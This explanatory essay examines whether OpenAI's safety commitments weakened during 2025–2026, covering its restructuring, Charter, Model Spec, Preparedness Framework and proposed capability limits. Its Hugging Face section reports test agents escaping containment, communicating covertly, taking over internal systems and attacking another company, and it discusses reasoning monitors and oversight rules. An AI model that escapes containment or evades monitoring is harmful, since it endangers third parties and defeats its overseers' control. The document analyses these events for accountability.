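These terms partly fill a legal gap, since generally only shareholders can enforce a public benefit corporation's stated purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can act for the public, and Delaware's legally represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized".

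### Two boards with mostly the same members

Critics were less confident, mainly because the nonprofit and the company it oversees have almost the same directors. When OpenAI completed the restructuring, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, explains that the nonprofit controls the company largely through its power to appoint and remove the company's directors. If those directors put the company first, it would largely be up to them to remove themselves. To address this, the agreement provides for annual training on their separate duties, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside counsel.

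OpenAI has a reasonable answer on safety. A director who sits on both boards must consider only the mission when dealing with safety and security, whichever board is meeting, so the two duties don't conflict on those questions. But it is hard to decide which questions those are, because a launch date, a staffing budget or a lobbying campaign can affect safety without anyone calling it a safety decision. Not For Private Gain calls it regrettable that the rule doesn't explicitly cover lobbying. OpenAI also hasn't published the September 2024 board resolution that details the committee's authority. Under the memorandum, only the committee's chair has to stay off the company's board, so the other members can serve on both.

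The nonprofit's control of OpenAI's board doesn't depend on the size of its stake, because it holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint directors. Ebrahim is therefore mistaken in writing that by keeping only 26% of the company's stock, the nonprofit in effect gave up nearly three-quarters of its control, another common objection, which Gioino repeats. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the nonprofit would choose the replacements. If every share has one vote and the nonprofit opposes a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining stock would have to support it. Microsoft, which holds 27% of the company, could then block the removal by voting with the nonprofit.

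The nonprofit's control lasts only as long as it holds the special shares. Its board decides whether to give them up, and most of the board's members also owe duties to the company.

Money may also influence the directors indirectly. The restructuring gave the nonprofit a right to more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain worries that this could bias the committee towards releasing models sooner. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, also lists personal conflicts of interest. Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The company's board decides for itself which of its members count as independent.

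Some critics think the details of a company's structure matter much less than its need for capital. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares OpenAI with Google, a conventional corporation, and Anthropic, a public benefit corporation with a separate trust, and concludes that all three end up resolving conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. The committee's two requests for delay are a small piece of evidence against this, though their weight is hard to judge without knowing what the delays cost.

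### The first year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) published a review of all 20 conditions. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on another eight, mostly because there was no public sign of a breach. It found possible breaches of three, including the mission-only rule, and rated the other four partly met, uncertain or not yet due. Under the agreement, attorneys general can ask OpenAI for evidence when they meet its staff, but the public has to trust them to do it.

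One condition was that, within a year, a second director would serve only on the nonprofit's board. In July 2026 OpenAI had added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but they joined the company's board as well as the nonprofit's, and each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. On 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board alone. Two of that board's eleven members then had no duties to the company.

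*OpenAI Report Card* calls this appointment the bare minimum, which is true of the number of people appointed. The choice of person is more informative, because a company that wanted an undemanding director could have found one more easily elsewhere. But the appointment is only modest evidence that OpenAI was serious about safety, because the company badly needed to look serious at the time. It made the appointment during an uproar over an incident in July, when its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

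OpenAI had not published its first annual report when Not For Private Gain finished its review. The memorandum sets no calendar date for the reports and requires only that they demonstrate progress towards the mission, so a long account of the nonprofit's grants might satisfy it. Not For Private Gain asked for more useful details: when the committee had intervened, what staff it had, and the wording of the contract that gives it its approval right. The coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

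Taylor's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit did little to reassure them. Asked whether the nonprofit employed anyone to do AI safety research, Taylor answered that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, which the nonprofit isn't expected to do, but "grantmaking organization" is a strange description of a body whose committee can halt the company's releases.

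Musk had accused Altman and others of betraying the nonprofit's mission for profit. The jury's verdict for OpenAI left both the restructuring and the mission in place. It settled Musk's claims, subject to appeal, but a plaintiff can lose for reasons unrelated to whether the defendant was faithful to its mission. The verdict didn't bind the attorneys general, because under the memorandum each side keeps its rights in any other litigation. *OpenAI Report Card* says that California has since opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and that investigation may show how willing the state is to use its powers.

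OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock-market listing in June 2026, as AP (2026) reported, and a listing would test the arrangement in a different way. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's special shares and the committee's contract will survive. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why the nonprofit still qualifies as a public charity, although Gioino described the 2024 form as the last on which OpenAI claimed tax-exempt status. The nonprofit has already filed for 2025, reporting a stake worth about $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

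### Weaker than what?

Whether the restructuring weakened OpenAI's safety commitments depends on the comparison. The table condenses one that Not For Private Gain drew up in 2025.

| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 proposal | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Safety decisions and the appointment of directors |
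| Can attorneys general oversee the business? | Yes, through the nonprofit | No | Yes, over the nonprofit's powers and the 20 conditions |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI once it exists? | Yes | No | No, apart from the powers above |

Before the restructuring, OpenAI's mission took priority over profit in every decision. Now it does so only on safety and security. The final agreement is much better than the proposal, but the proposal never took effect, so what OpenAI gave up should be measured against the earlier arrangement.

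The comparison is closer on safety itself. The old nonprofit board formally had broad powers, but when it used them to fire Altman in 2023, he was back within days. The new duty covers less, but it is explicit, and a state official can enforce it in court. OpenAI accepted this more enforceable commitment in October 2025, but someone who read only the tax form would think it abandoned a safety commitment the following month.

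The attorneys general made the duty a condition of letting the deal through, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's leaders cared more about safety. With so much investment at stake, a company indifferent to safety would probably have signed too. The December 2024 proposal is better evidence of what OpenAI wanted, since it came before most of the bargaining with the states. OpenAI's leaders were then willing to end the nonprofit's control of the business and offered no rule putting safety ahead of shareholders. Investors' demands explain much of this, and an opening bid can overstate what a company wants. Still, the proposal suggests a lower priority on safety far more strongly than the removal of "safely" from the mission statement does.

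## OpenAI's Charter and its 2026 principles

The mission sentence on OpenAI's 2024 tax form had been in the company's Charter since 2018. The Charter is about 420 words long, and most of it is more specific than the mission. Its commitments fall under four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. Under long-term safety, OpenAI promised, unusually for a company, to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

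*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, set out five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The table puts the Charter's commitments next to the closest passages in the new text.

| Charter, 2018 | *Our principles*, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Broad benefits: use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all, and avoid uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power | Democratization: resist the concentration of power, and don't leave key decisions to AI labs alone | Kept and extended |
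| Broad benefits: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity"; minimise conflicts of interest | Nothing | Dropped |
| Long-term safety: do the research needed to make AGI safe, and get other developers to adopt it | Resilience: make safe systems and "continue to do great work on technical alignment" | Research kept, its spread to others dropped |
| Long-term safety: stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI first, and help it | Resilience: expect periods of collaboration on serious problems "before proceeding further" | Dropped, with a different sentence added |
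| Technical leadership: stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities | Nothing explicit, though Altman defends "buying huge amounts of compute" | Dropped as a stated aim |
| Cooperation: work with other institutions and share safety, policy and standards research | Resilience: work with companies, governments and society on new risks, partly with the nonprofit's money | Cooperation kept, sharing of research dropped |
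| Nothing | Empowerment: give users broad latitude while minimising harm | Added |
| Nothing | Universal prosperity: make AI infrastructure much cheaper, and perhaps find new economic models | Added |
| Nothing | Adaptability: update positions, and be open about changes of principle | Added |

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interests. Since the restructuring, OpenAI's directors have had to weigh stockholders' interests on everything except safety and security, so Altman would have had trouble repeating the 2018 Charter's sentence about a fiduciary duty to humanity. This omission, like the missing financial clause on the tax form, matches a change that was already public.

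Some of the additions favour caution. Altman wrote that OpenAI would err "on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and relax constraints as evidence came in. His one example of a future change of principle was giving up some empowerment for more resilience. But he also called OpenAI's earlier nervousness about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, "a misplaced worry".

The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* treats the document mainly as a justification for business decisions. Altman offers a choice between a handful of companies controlling superintelligence and people holding decentralised power. As The Decoder points out, he leaves out a market with many competing providers. OpenAI can therefore remain a central supplier and still present itself as a force for decentralisation. This is a good reason to discount the passages on infrastructure and access, which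 any company selling AI would endorse. It is a weaker reason to discount the sentence about collaboration, because acting on that sentence could cost OpenAI money.

### Periods of collaboration

Altman wrote that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure that it has "sufficiently solved serious alignment, safety, or societal problems" before going further.

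The 2026 sentence applies whoever is ahead, so it includes a situation that the Charter does not cover. Under the Charter's stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI gives way only when another developer is ahead. If OpenAI has the lead, the clause gives it no reason to slow down, however dangerous its models are.

On the other hand, the new sentence has much less force than the old clause, despite its wider scope. "We commit" has become "we expect", so OpenAI could carry on with its work without breaking a commitment. It would also decide for itself when it had sufficiently solved a problem.

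### Reports that the Charter was replaced

In the Euronews article *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais presented the five principles as an update of the 2018 Charter and wrote that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. That overstates the change, because OpenAI hadn't withdrawn the Charter. The full text, including the clause about stepping aside, was still on its website on 16 August 2026, nearly four months after Altman's post.

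The mistake is understandable, because Altman introduced the five as "the principles that guide our work" and never mentioned the Charter. In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) again described its work as guided by "five core principles", meaning the new ones. The company has two published sets of principles, and it has stopped citing the Charter, which contains its most demanding promise.

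Under adaptability, Altman promised that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". He didn't say in the same post whether the stop-and-assist clause still applied, though it was the obvious place to do so. This counts somewhat against OpenAI, because a company that had changed its view of the clause could have briefly said so, while one that wanted to drop the promise without controversy would have preferred to leave its status vague.

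### Whether the clause could ever bind

The clause addresses a real problem, which is that developers in a race have a reason to skip safety work that might make them lose the lead. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of OpenAI and eighteen months ahead of everyone else. While OpenAI keeps competing, the leader can spend at most six months on extra precautions and still be first. If OpenAI stops, the leader can spend up to eighteen months on them, with help from OpenAI's researchers.

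But OpenAI named nobody to decide when the conditions are met. Someone would have to judge whether a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, how close it is to AGI, and whether it would get there before OpenAI. By default, OpenAI's own leaders would make these judgments, at the time when they would have the most to lose by no longer competing. The two-year trigger is only an example of what a condition "might be", and the case-by-case agreements would need the rival's consent. So an outsider would find it very hard to show that OpenAI had broken the promise.

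The suggested trigger also works badly unless one company is clearly ahead. Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone builds AGI within two years, and four companies, including OpenAI, are equally likely to be first. If "success" means getting there first, each company has a 20% chance, and no rival comes near the 50% threshold. If it means building AGI at all within two years, all three rivals might pass the threshold at the same time, and OpenAI would have no rule for choosing which one to help.

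Some critics think the clause should already apply to a rival, and Anthropic is the obvious candidate. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Its AI had also just proved the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem open since 1859. So Anthropic has some claim to be safety-conscious and is plainly very capable.

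That isn't enough to meet the Charter's conditions. OpenAI defined AGI as systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", and even a spectacular proof is a small part of that. The proof also doesn't show that Anthropic would reach AGI before OpenAI. The critics have a stronger case if they only ask OpenAI to explain why the clause doesn't apply. A company that meant to keep this promise would need an up-to-date estimate of its rivals' chances of reaching AGI and someone responsible for acting on it. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced either.

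OpenAI has meanwhile behaved like an ordinary competitor. Desmarais notes that when Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted access to its AI in February 2026, OpenAI signed its own deal with the military.

The best defence of dropping the clause is that OpenAI's theory of safety has changed. The clause would concentrate AGI development in one careful project. In April 2026, as Desmarais recounts, Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy is to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. On that view, helping a single project win would be a mistake even if it were safety-conscious. The argument is coherent, but it also suits a company that sells access to AI.

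This makes adaptation a plausible explanation, but correction fits at least as well, because it is hard to find any sign that OpenAI ever prepared to carry out the promise. OpenAI dropped a clause that sounded specific, gave no explanation, and put something vaguer in its place, which would normally suggest a weaker commitment. But if the promise was never a working commitment, its removal is better evidence of how to read the 2018 Charter than of any change in priorities in 2026.

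### Twelve mentions of AGI, then two

Desmarais also concluded that OpenAI was less concerned with AGI than it used to be. A word count seems to support this. "AGI" appears twelve times in the Charter and twice in *Our principles*, which is about two and a half times as long, so the rate fell from roughly 29 mentions per thousand words to 2.

It is less clear whether the fall in mentions of "AGI" means anything. The Charter and the 2026 principles contain the same mission sentence about AGI, and OpenAI repeated it in another text in June, where it also said that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control". Altman also used other terms for similar things, such as "superintelligence" and "truly general AI".

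The count of safety words also depends on which words are included, so OpenAI's critics and defenders can each cite an accurate figure. "Safe" and "safety" appear eight times in the Charter and three times in the 2026 principles. If the count also includes harm, risk and the alignment of AI with human values, the totals are ten and nine, though the rate is still lower in the 2026 principles because they are longer.

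A further problem is that critics have treated movement in both directions as a bad sign. In 2023, when OpenAI put "AGI focus" at the top of its staff values, they worried about a move towards AGI language. In 2026 they worried about a move away from it. Let $W$ be the hypothesis that OpenAI's priority on safety has fallen, and let $T$, $A$ and $N$ stand for a move towards AGI language, a move away from it and no change. A reader's initial estimate has to equal the average of the estimates that each outcome would produce, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

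$$P(W) = P(W \mid T)P(T) + P(W \mid A)P(A) + P(W \mid N)P(N).$$

Suppose a reader starts with a 50% estimate that OpenAI's safety commitments have weakened, gives each of the two kinds of change a 25% probability, and would raise the estimate to 60% after either. There is then a 50% probability that OpenAI leaves the text alone, and in that case the estimate must fall to 40%. Anyone alarmed by both kinds of change should therefore be reassured whenever OpenAI leaves a document unchanged. Few critics seem reassured that the Charter has kept its 2018 wording.

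The critics could reply that the context was different. In 2023 the fear was that focusing on a single goal would leave too little concern for consequences, and in 2026 it was that a company selling products would neglect long-term dangers. Both fears may be reasonable. If so, the evidence for them is in other facts, such as the compute that the Superalignment team didn't get or the missing stop-and-assist clause, and the number of times OpenAI wrote "AGI" adds almost nothing.

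### The October 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI was more open about its next revision, which was to the Model Spec. This document publicly describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so it directs the models more than it restricts the company. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

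OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the update was needed because models were taking more consequential actions and needed good judgment in situations their instructions didn't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that OpenAI changed some default behaviours and retired much of its detailed style guidance.

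OpenAI also supplied a changelog, and outsiders could compare the versions. Mowshowitz (2026) did so in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. The red lines hadn't changed, and neither had the basic ranking of whose instructions a model follows when they conflict.

Mowshowitz did find some losses. OpenAI moved the rule about controlling and communicating side effects from root level, which only OpenAI can change, to user level, where a user can override it. According to an Anthropic model that Mowshowitz consulted, this made no practical difference, given what users could already do. OpenAI also put less emphasis on physical harm when explaining what root-level rules are for. It dropped the sections on loving humanity and being curious because it classed them as style guidance, though Mowshowitz objected that loving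 humanity isn't a style.

The changes also strengthened some safety commitments. Under a new section, models should support oversight, correction and shutdown, and flag any evidence that they are misaligned. They must not get around a restriction by delegating the task. They should also treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly told otherwise. The Hugging Face incident gave OpenAI a clear reason to want that last rule.

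OpenAI removed "love humanity" from its rules for AI, but that deletion alone gives a misleading picture of the revision. The new text serves the same purpose as the old, and OpenAI explained its reasons and kept the strictest prohibitions. The revision is most naturally read as adaptation, although the weaker rule on side effects is slight evidence against that reading.

### Limits on superintelligence

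A month later, on 30 November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They gave keeping people in control as the reason both to continue building AI and to limit it.

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had already argued in 2023 for democratic decisions about the limits of such systems, as The Decoder reported at the time. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) reported in October that limits on how smart a model may be were a main topic at The Curve, an annual conference for AI executives, officials and nonprofit leaders.

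*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal, under which developers would agree on shared limits that could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

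Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be "beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). In April, Altman had described alignment as a problem to solve before going further. By November, OpenAI took the more cautious view that solving it might not be enough.

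Constantin also notes that the statement leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, and what would happen if one didn't. The stop-and-assist clause has a similar defect, since OpenAI described a condition but gave nobody the job of judging whether it had been met.

For measuring progress, OpenAI suggested perplexity, which it called its "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model predicts the next token, meaning a word or part of a word. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came in position $i$ of a text with $N$ tokens, then

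$$\text{perplexity} = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N\right)^{-1/N}.$$

Suppose a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Better predictors have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, prefers perplexity to standard benchmarks because developers can game the benchmarks, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientific officer, answered that developers could game perplexity too, and that it doesn't correlate well with a model's full range of abilities. Kaplan also warned that it could push developers towards post-training, the training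 a model gets after it has learned to predict text. This is a serious objection to using perplexity as a limit, because a developer could keep its score within the rules and still use post-training to make the model far better at, say, hacking.

Brock (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, arguing that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. Brock cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that intelligence, as measured, is "what the tests test". But regulators can set a limit without a theory of intelligence if they have a number that reliably changes as the danger grows. Kaplan's doubts are more damaging because they are about whether perplexity is such a number.

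In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) more bluntly called the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is fair as a description of the shared limits, which OpenAI could support indefinitely without anyone setting a figure. It is less fair as a description of the demand for safeguards, which would put the burden of proof on the developer if somebody had the authority to enforce it.

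Landymore thought the story belonged in a satirical newspaper, since Altman himself runs one of the companies that worried him. Altman answers that OpenAI had already paused training its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", and that cautious companies will fall behind without shared rules. Pachocki likewise thinks that any company that slows down alone risks handing control of the technology to one that won't. OpenAI had responded to the fear of a race in 2018 with a promise about its own conduct, but in 2026 it responded mainly with a proposal for the whole industry.

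Anthropic made a smaller but more definite promise on the same day. Landymore reports that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for 60. Two weeks isn't long, but Anthropic's staff can tell whether the company has waited. OpenAI's proposal contains no comparable figure, so for now it commits the company to almost nothing. Even so, proposing limits that nobody can yet enforce should count slightly in OpenAI's favour if leaving an almost unenforceable clause out of the April principles counts slightly against it.

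## OpenAI's safety rules and what it did under them

OpenAI had its own rules for dangerous models long before it proposed limits for the whole industry. In August 2026, it had to apply the strictest of these rules for the first time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each.

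| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps novices create known threats | Helps experts create highly dangerous new threats, or does all the work without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or removes similar bottlenecks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without people, or carries out novel attacks given only a goal |
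| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, for example by cutting the time between model generations to a fifth of what it was in 2024 |

Before releasing a model at the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the Critical level it needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In April 2025 OpenAI hadn't worked out what safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, so its rule was to "halt further development" until it had.

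The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides. That person also appoints the group's members and can act without consulting them. The board can reverse a decision, and since the restructuring the nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release. Having to overrule colleagues on the record may somewhat deter an executive who wants to release a risky model, but nobody below the board can stop the release.

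### The 2025 revision

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

Some of the changes were improvements. OpenAI made AI self-improvement a separate category and wrote much more about the danger of a misaligned model acting inside the company. It also stopped judging safeguards by rerunning its capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach it now called flawed. A model that refuses the test questions can look harmless even if a determined user could get around the refusals.

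OpenAI also narrowed the framework. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics, gave less priority to safety drills, and dropped persuasion altogether. In the 2023 version, a model reached the Critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI now argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and was better handled by its usage policies. Mowshowitz was unconvinced by this argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. An assessment by OpenAI's own model o3 called it "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research topic.

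*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis on the site AI Lab Watch, called the new version "clearly better but underspecified" and "totally inadequate" for the risk of misaligned models. Its main criticism was that OpenAI never said how confident it had to be that a safeguard worked. That criticism seems right, because the strict-sounding phrase "sufficiently minimize" leaves OpenAI's leaders to decide what is sufficient.

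### If a rival releases a dangerous model

The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires in a risk area if another developer releases a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

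This clause lets OpenAI's safeguards depend on what its competitors do, so they are not a unilateral commitment. Until February 2026, Anthropic had a unilateral promise to pause. A sensible argument for the clause is that if attackers can already get the same help from a rival's model, strict safeguards at OpenAI inconvenience honest users and protect almost nobody.

But the conditions allow a large drop in safeguards. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI requires an 8, and a careless rival releases a model with a 3. OpenAI could then go down to 4 and still be more protective than the rival, and so could any other developer with the same clause. The careful companies could all end up only just above the rival. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but it gets easier to meet as the rival's model spreads, because one more poorly guarded model then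 adds less danger.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause. But when the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it weighs the existing risk from other companies' models, among other factors. The clause's conditions don't apply to that ordinary judgement, so a rival's carelessness could affect a decision without OpenAI telling anyone.

The framework's change log describes the new clause as an approach for "maintaining responsible safeguards" if another company releases a dangerous system. Few readers would guess from this that the clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards. Zhu found that companies often fail to flag this kind of weakening in their accounts of their revisions.

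### A second framework for regulators

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published another set of rules, its Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices meet California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a "watered-down" version of the Preparedness Framework. SB 53 makes the new framework enforceable, but OpenAI left out some of its strongest promises, including the rule about halting development at the Critical level. The new framework applies largely to models that OpenAI releases, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers models the company uses internally. The new framework also doesn't give the Safety Advisory Group the job of deciding whether a model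 has crossed a threshold. On outside testing, OpenAI wrote only that it "may solicit and obtain input".

The complaint about outside testing is the weakest of these. Even in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised such tests only if it thought a model warranted them, and only "when available and feasible", which isn't much firmer than "may". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document written for regulators, also covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't track as categories. Harmful manipulation is close to persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped about a year earlier.

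The missing halt rule is more serious, but it is weak evidence about OpenAI's priorities, because lawyers at almost any company would advise against adding a promise the law doesn't require to a document that can lead to fines. The omission does show that the halt rule binds OpenAI only loosely, since breaking it would probably damage only the company's reputation.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to go further and require companies to monitor models during training and testing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) points out that the company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI software company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought the rules might be needed anyway. OpenAI was already paying for such monitoring,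 so the requirement would add little to its costs. Still, it was asking the state to enforce a duty that its own Frontier Governance Framework had largely left out.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had good reason to change its mind about monitoring after its models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that it was testing the models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. The models ran as many separate agents. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and offline, but they found ways to communicate and reach the internet, then searched other companies' systems for test answers. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the attack. Agents also gained control of parts of OpenAI's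 own research systems.

OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, Not For Private Gain reports, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". A week later the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team repaired it and let the tests resume. The leaders handling the outage didn't know about the message board. The agents were online again by 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems within days. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI linked it to its own models.

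OpenAI had software that monitored its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate probably overstates how well the monitors would have worked at the time, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI also found that the normal ChatGPT setup could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in such tests more than 100-fold. The company therefore had useful protections that it applied to its customers' models but not to the models it was testing internally.

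It is unclear whether this broke the Preparedness Framework. A model at the High level for cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI could argue that a test isn't a deployment. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts thought the attack showed a Critical capability. If they were right, the model should have had stronger safeguards throughout its development. But OpenAI finds out how capable a model is by testing it, and the rules were mostly about what OpenAI must do once it has the results, whereas this model attacked another company during the test.

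Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious, partly because its models had to find unknown flaws to escape, whereas Anthropic's and Meta's incidents came from misconfigured test environments. That difference is partly in OpenAI's favour, since it had at least tried to contain its models, but the weeks of missed warnings count against it more heavily. Similar accidents at its rivals suggest that the whole industry had neglected the safety of internal testing, which makes the incident weaker evidence that OpenAI in particular had come to care less about safety.

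### The training pauses

After the incident, OpenAI stopped or delayed several kinds of work, some of it because of Astra, its next major model. The table combines dates from three 2026 OpenAI documents, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* and *Path to Astra*. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

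| What OpenAI paused | When | Restart |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use online tools | Immediately after the incident | One workload at a time, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | For two weeks, following the incident | At a smaller scale |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | After the incident | 28 August |
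| Work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules | From 7 August | As each workload met the rules; many were still paused on 18 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still paused on 1 September | No date given |

Altman later mentioned a September pause. OpenAI's posts put the main pauses in July and August, so he may have meant the smaller runs still on hold at the start of September, or a later pause that the company hasn't described in the same detail. There is no good public record of a separate autumn pause with its own scope and restart date.

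Even a company with little interest in safety would have made some of these expensive pauses, since OpenAI could hardly have carried on as normal while agents had administrator access to one of its research clusters. The delay to the largest run is better evidence of a commitment to safety. OpenAI held that run back for up to six weeks, partly to gather more evidence that its models were aligned, which goes beyond repairing a security hole. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. This monitoring may be the most informative evidence, because the company has to keep paying for it after the publicity ends.

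### The first Critical model

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it released the model (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

As a precaution, OpenAI initially restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and it acknowledged that this would hinder some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It also built a simulated test based on the Hugging Face incident. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, while Astra did so in none. This is encouraging, though OpenAI was training its models not to repeat that incident.

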